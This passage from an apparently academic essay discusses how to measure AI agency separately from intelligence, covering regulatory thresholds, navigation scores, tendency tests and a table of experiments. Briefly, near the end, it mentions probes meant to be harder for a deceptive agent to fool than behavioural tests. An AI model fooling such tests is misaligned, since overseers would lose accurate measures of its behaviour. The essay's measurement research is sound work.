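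The first argument is stronger for some capacities than for others. Internal state, outcome revision and horizon seem to rise together in AI agents. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves greatly improved its results on ARC-AGI-3, and the agent that worked for ten days on one experiment depended on its saved files. A single score for those three might be useful. Initiation is easier to change separately, because a developer can add or remove a timer without affecting how well the model handles a long task.

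Self-maintenance is the dimension of agency most clearly separable from the others. Chai and Railton observe that the earliest living agents had to secure what they needed to survive and reproduce, so in nature agency developed along with survival. AI systems never faced that requirement, because people have built and maintained them from the start. The link between these capacities in animals is therefore weak evidence that they will occur together in machines.

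Thresholds do not require a single scale either, since each dimension can have its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for systems with little autonomy, continuous monitoring for highly autonomous ones, and comprehensive safety measures for those that act in the physical world. Their grades add up to 14 for the Waymo car and 13 for Claude, but a rule that treated the two alike would make little sense, because only the car needs road-safety tests. Separate thresholds require more rules and more testing, so a regulator with few staff might reasonably use a total to decide which systems to examine first.

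### Measuring agency apart from intelligence

Boddy and Joseph object that tests of AI agents usually measure agency and intelligence together. An agent that fails a long task may have lacked the skill, or had it and stopped trying.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey the tests available for five dimensions of agency and report that no standard repository of them existed. One common score for navigation gives each successful trip

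ℓ / max(*p*, ℓ),

where ℓ is the length of the shortest route and *p* is the length of the route the agent took. A failed trip scores zero, and a successful trip that is twice as long as necessary scores 0.5. But a robot that a skilled person steered by remote control would score close to 1, so a high score does not show that the robot found its own way.

Researchers disagree about how closely agency and intelligence are linked. Dung counts bacteria as minimal agents even though they don't seem intelligent, but expects long-term planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence. Chai and Railton see the two as closely connected, because agents learn by acting and comparing the results with what they expected. These views are compatible, since agency may help intelligence develop even though a particular system can have much more of one than of the other.

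One way to separate them is to distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need (2026)* measures tendencies such as risk aversion and offering opinions on unfamiliar subjects. It finds that systems with similar capabilities perform differently, in predictable ways, when their tendencies differ.

The same approach could work for initiation. Suppose one assistant finds 90 out of 100 forgotten invoices when its user asks it to look, and raises 30 when nobody asks. Another finds 60 on request and raises 45 unprompted. The second is less skilled, but the number it raises unprompted is three quarters of the number it finds on request, while for the first assistant it is one third. This doesn't fully separate initiation from skill, because noticing that something is worth checking also takes skill.

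Boddy and Joseph propose measuring agency from a model's internal activity instead of its behaviour. They divide agency into preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation, and goal persistence. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activity, would estimate each dimension, and an operator could turn each one up or down with a slider. They hope this would be harder for a deceptive agent to fool than a behavioural test, but they present it as a proposal that still needs testing.

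*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder (2025)* argues that neither behaviour nor probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises a classifier that separates models trained with sparse feedback from models trained with dense feedback, on the theory that sparse feedback produces goal-directedness. The classifier could separate the two groups perfectly even if the theory were false. This is a serious problem for probes in general, because somebody has to choose the examples they learn from. The problem matters less for questions such as whether a system acts without a request, because an observer can answer them without first deciding what the system's goals are.

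The tests below draw on methods from the literature, and each has a comparison to help rule out other explanations.

| Capacity | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Remove all triggers, as in the Idle-Gap Test, then present the same trigger when there is reason to act and when there is not | Ask directly for the same action |
| Internal state | Copy a conversation into branches and check that they agree on an earlier secret choice, as in the Hangman experiment | Put the choice in the text and check that the system can use it |
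| Outcome revision | Make an outcome worthless and see whether the system stops pursuing it, as in the devaluation experiments that Dung recommends | Ask which outcomes are still worth having |
| Horizon | Set one long task, as METR does | Set the same steps one at a time |
| Constitutive self-maintenance | Disable a part and see whether the system restores it, as López-Díaz and Gershenson propose | Check who supplied the new part and the tools |

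On the horizon dimension, suppose an agent completes each of 20 steps 99 per cent of the time when given them separately. If failures are independent, it should complete the whole sequence about 82 per cent of the time. If it completes the sequence only 40 per cent of the time, it probably has trouble organising the work.

Horizon is still the hardest of the five to separate from intelligence. Working out the steps is often the hardest part of a long task, so an experimenter who lists the steps has already done that part for the agent. Constitutive self-maintenance is the easiest to separate, because a bacterium passes the test without planning or understanding anything.
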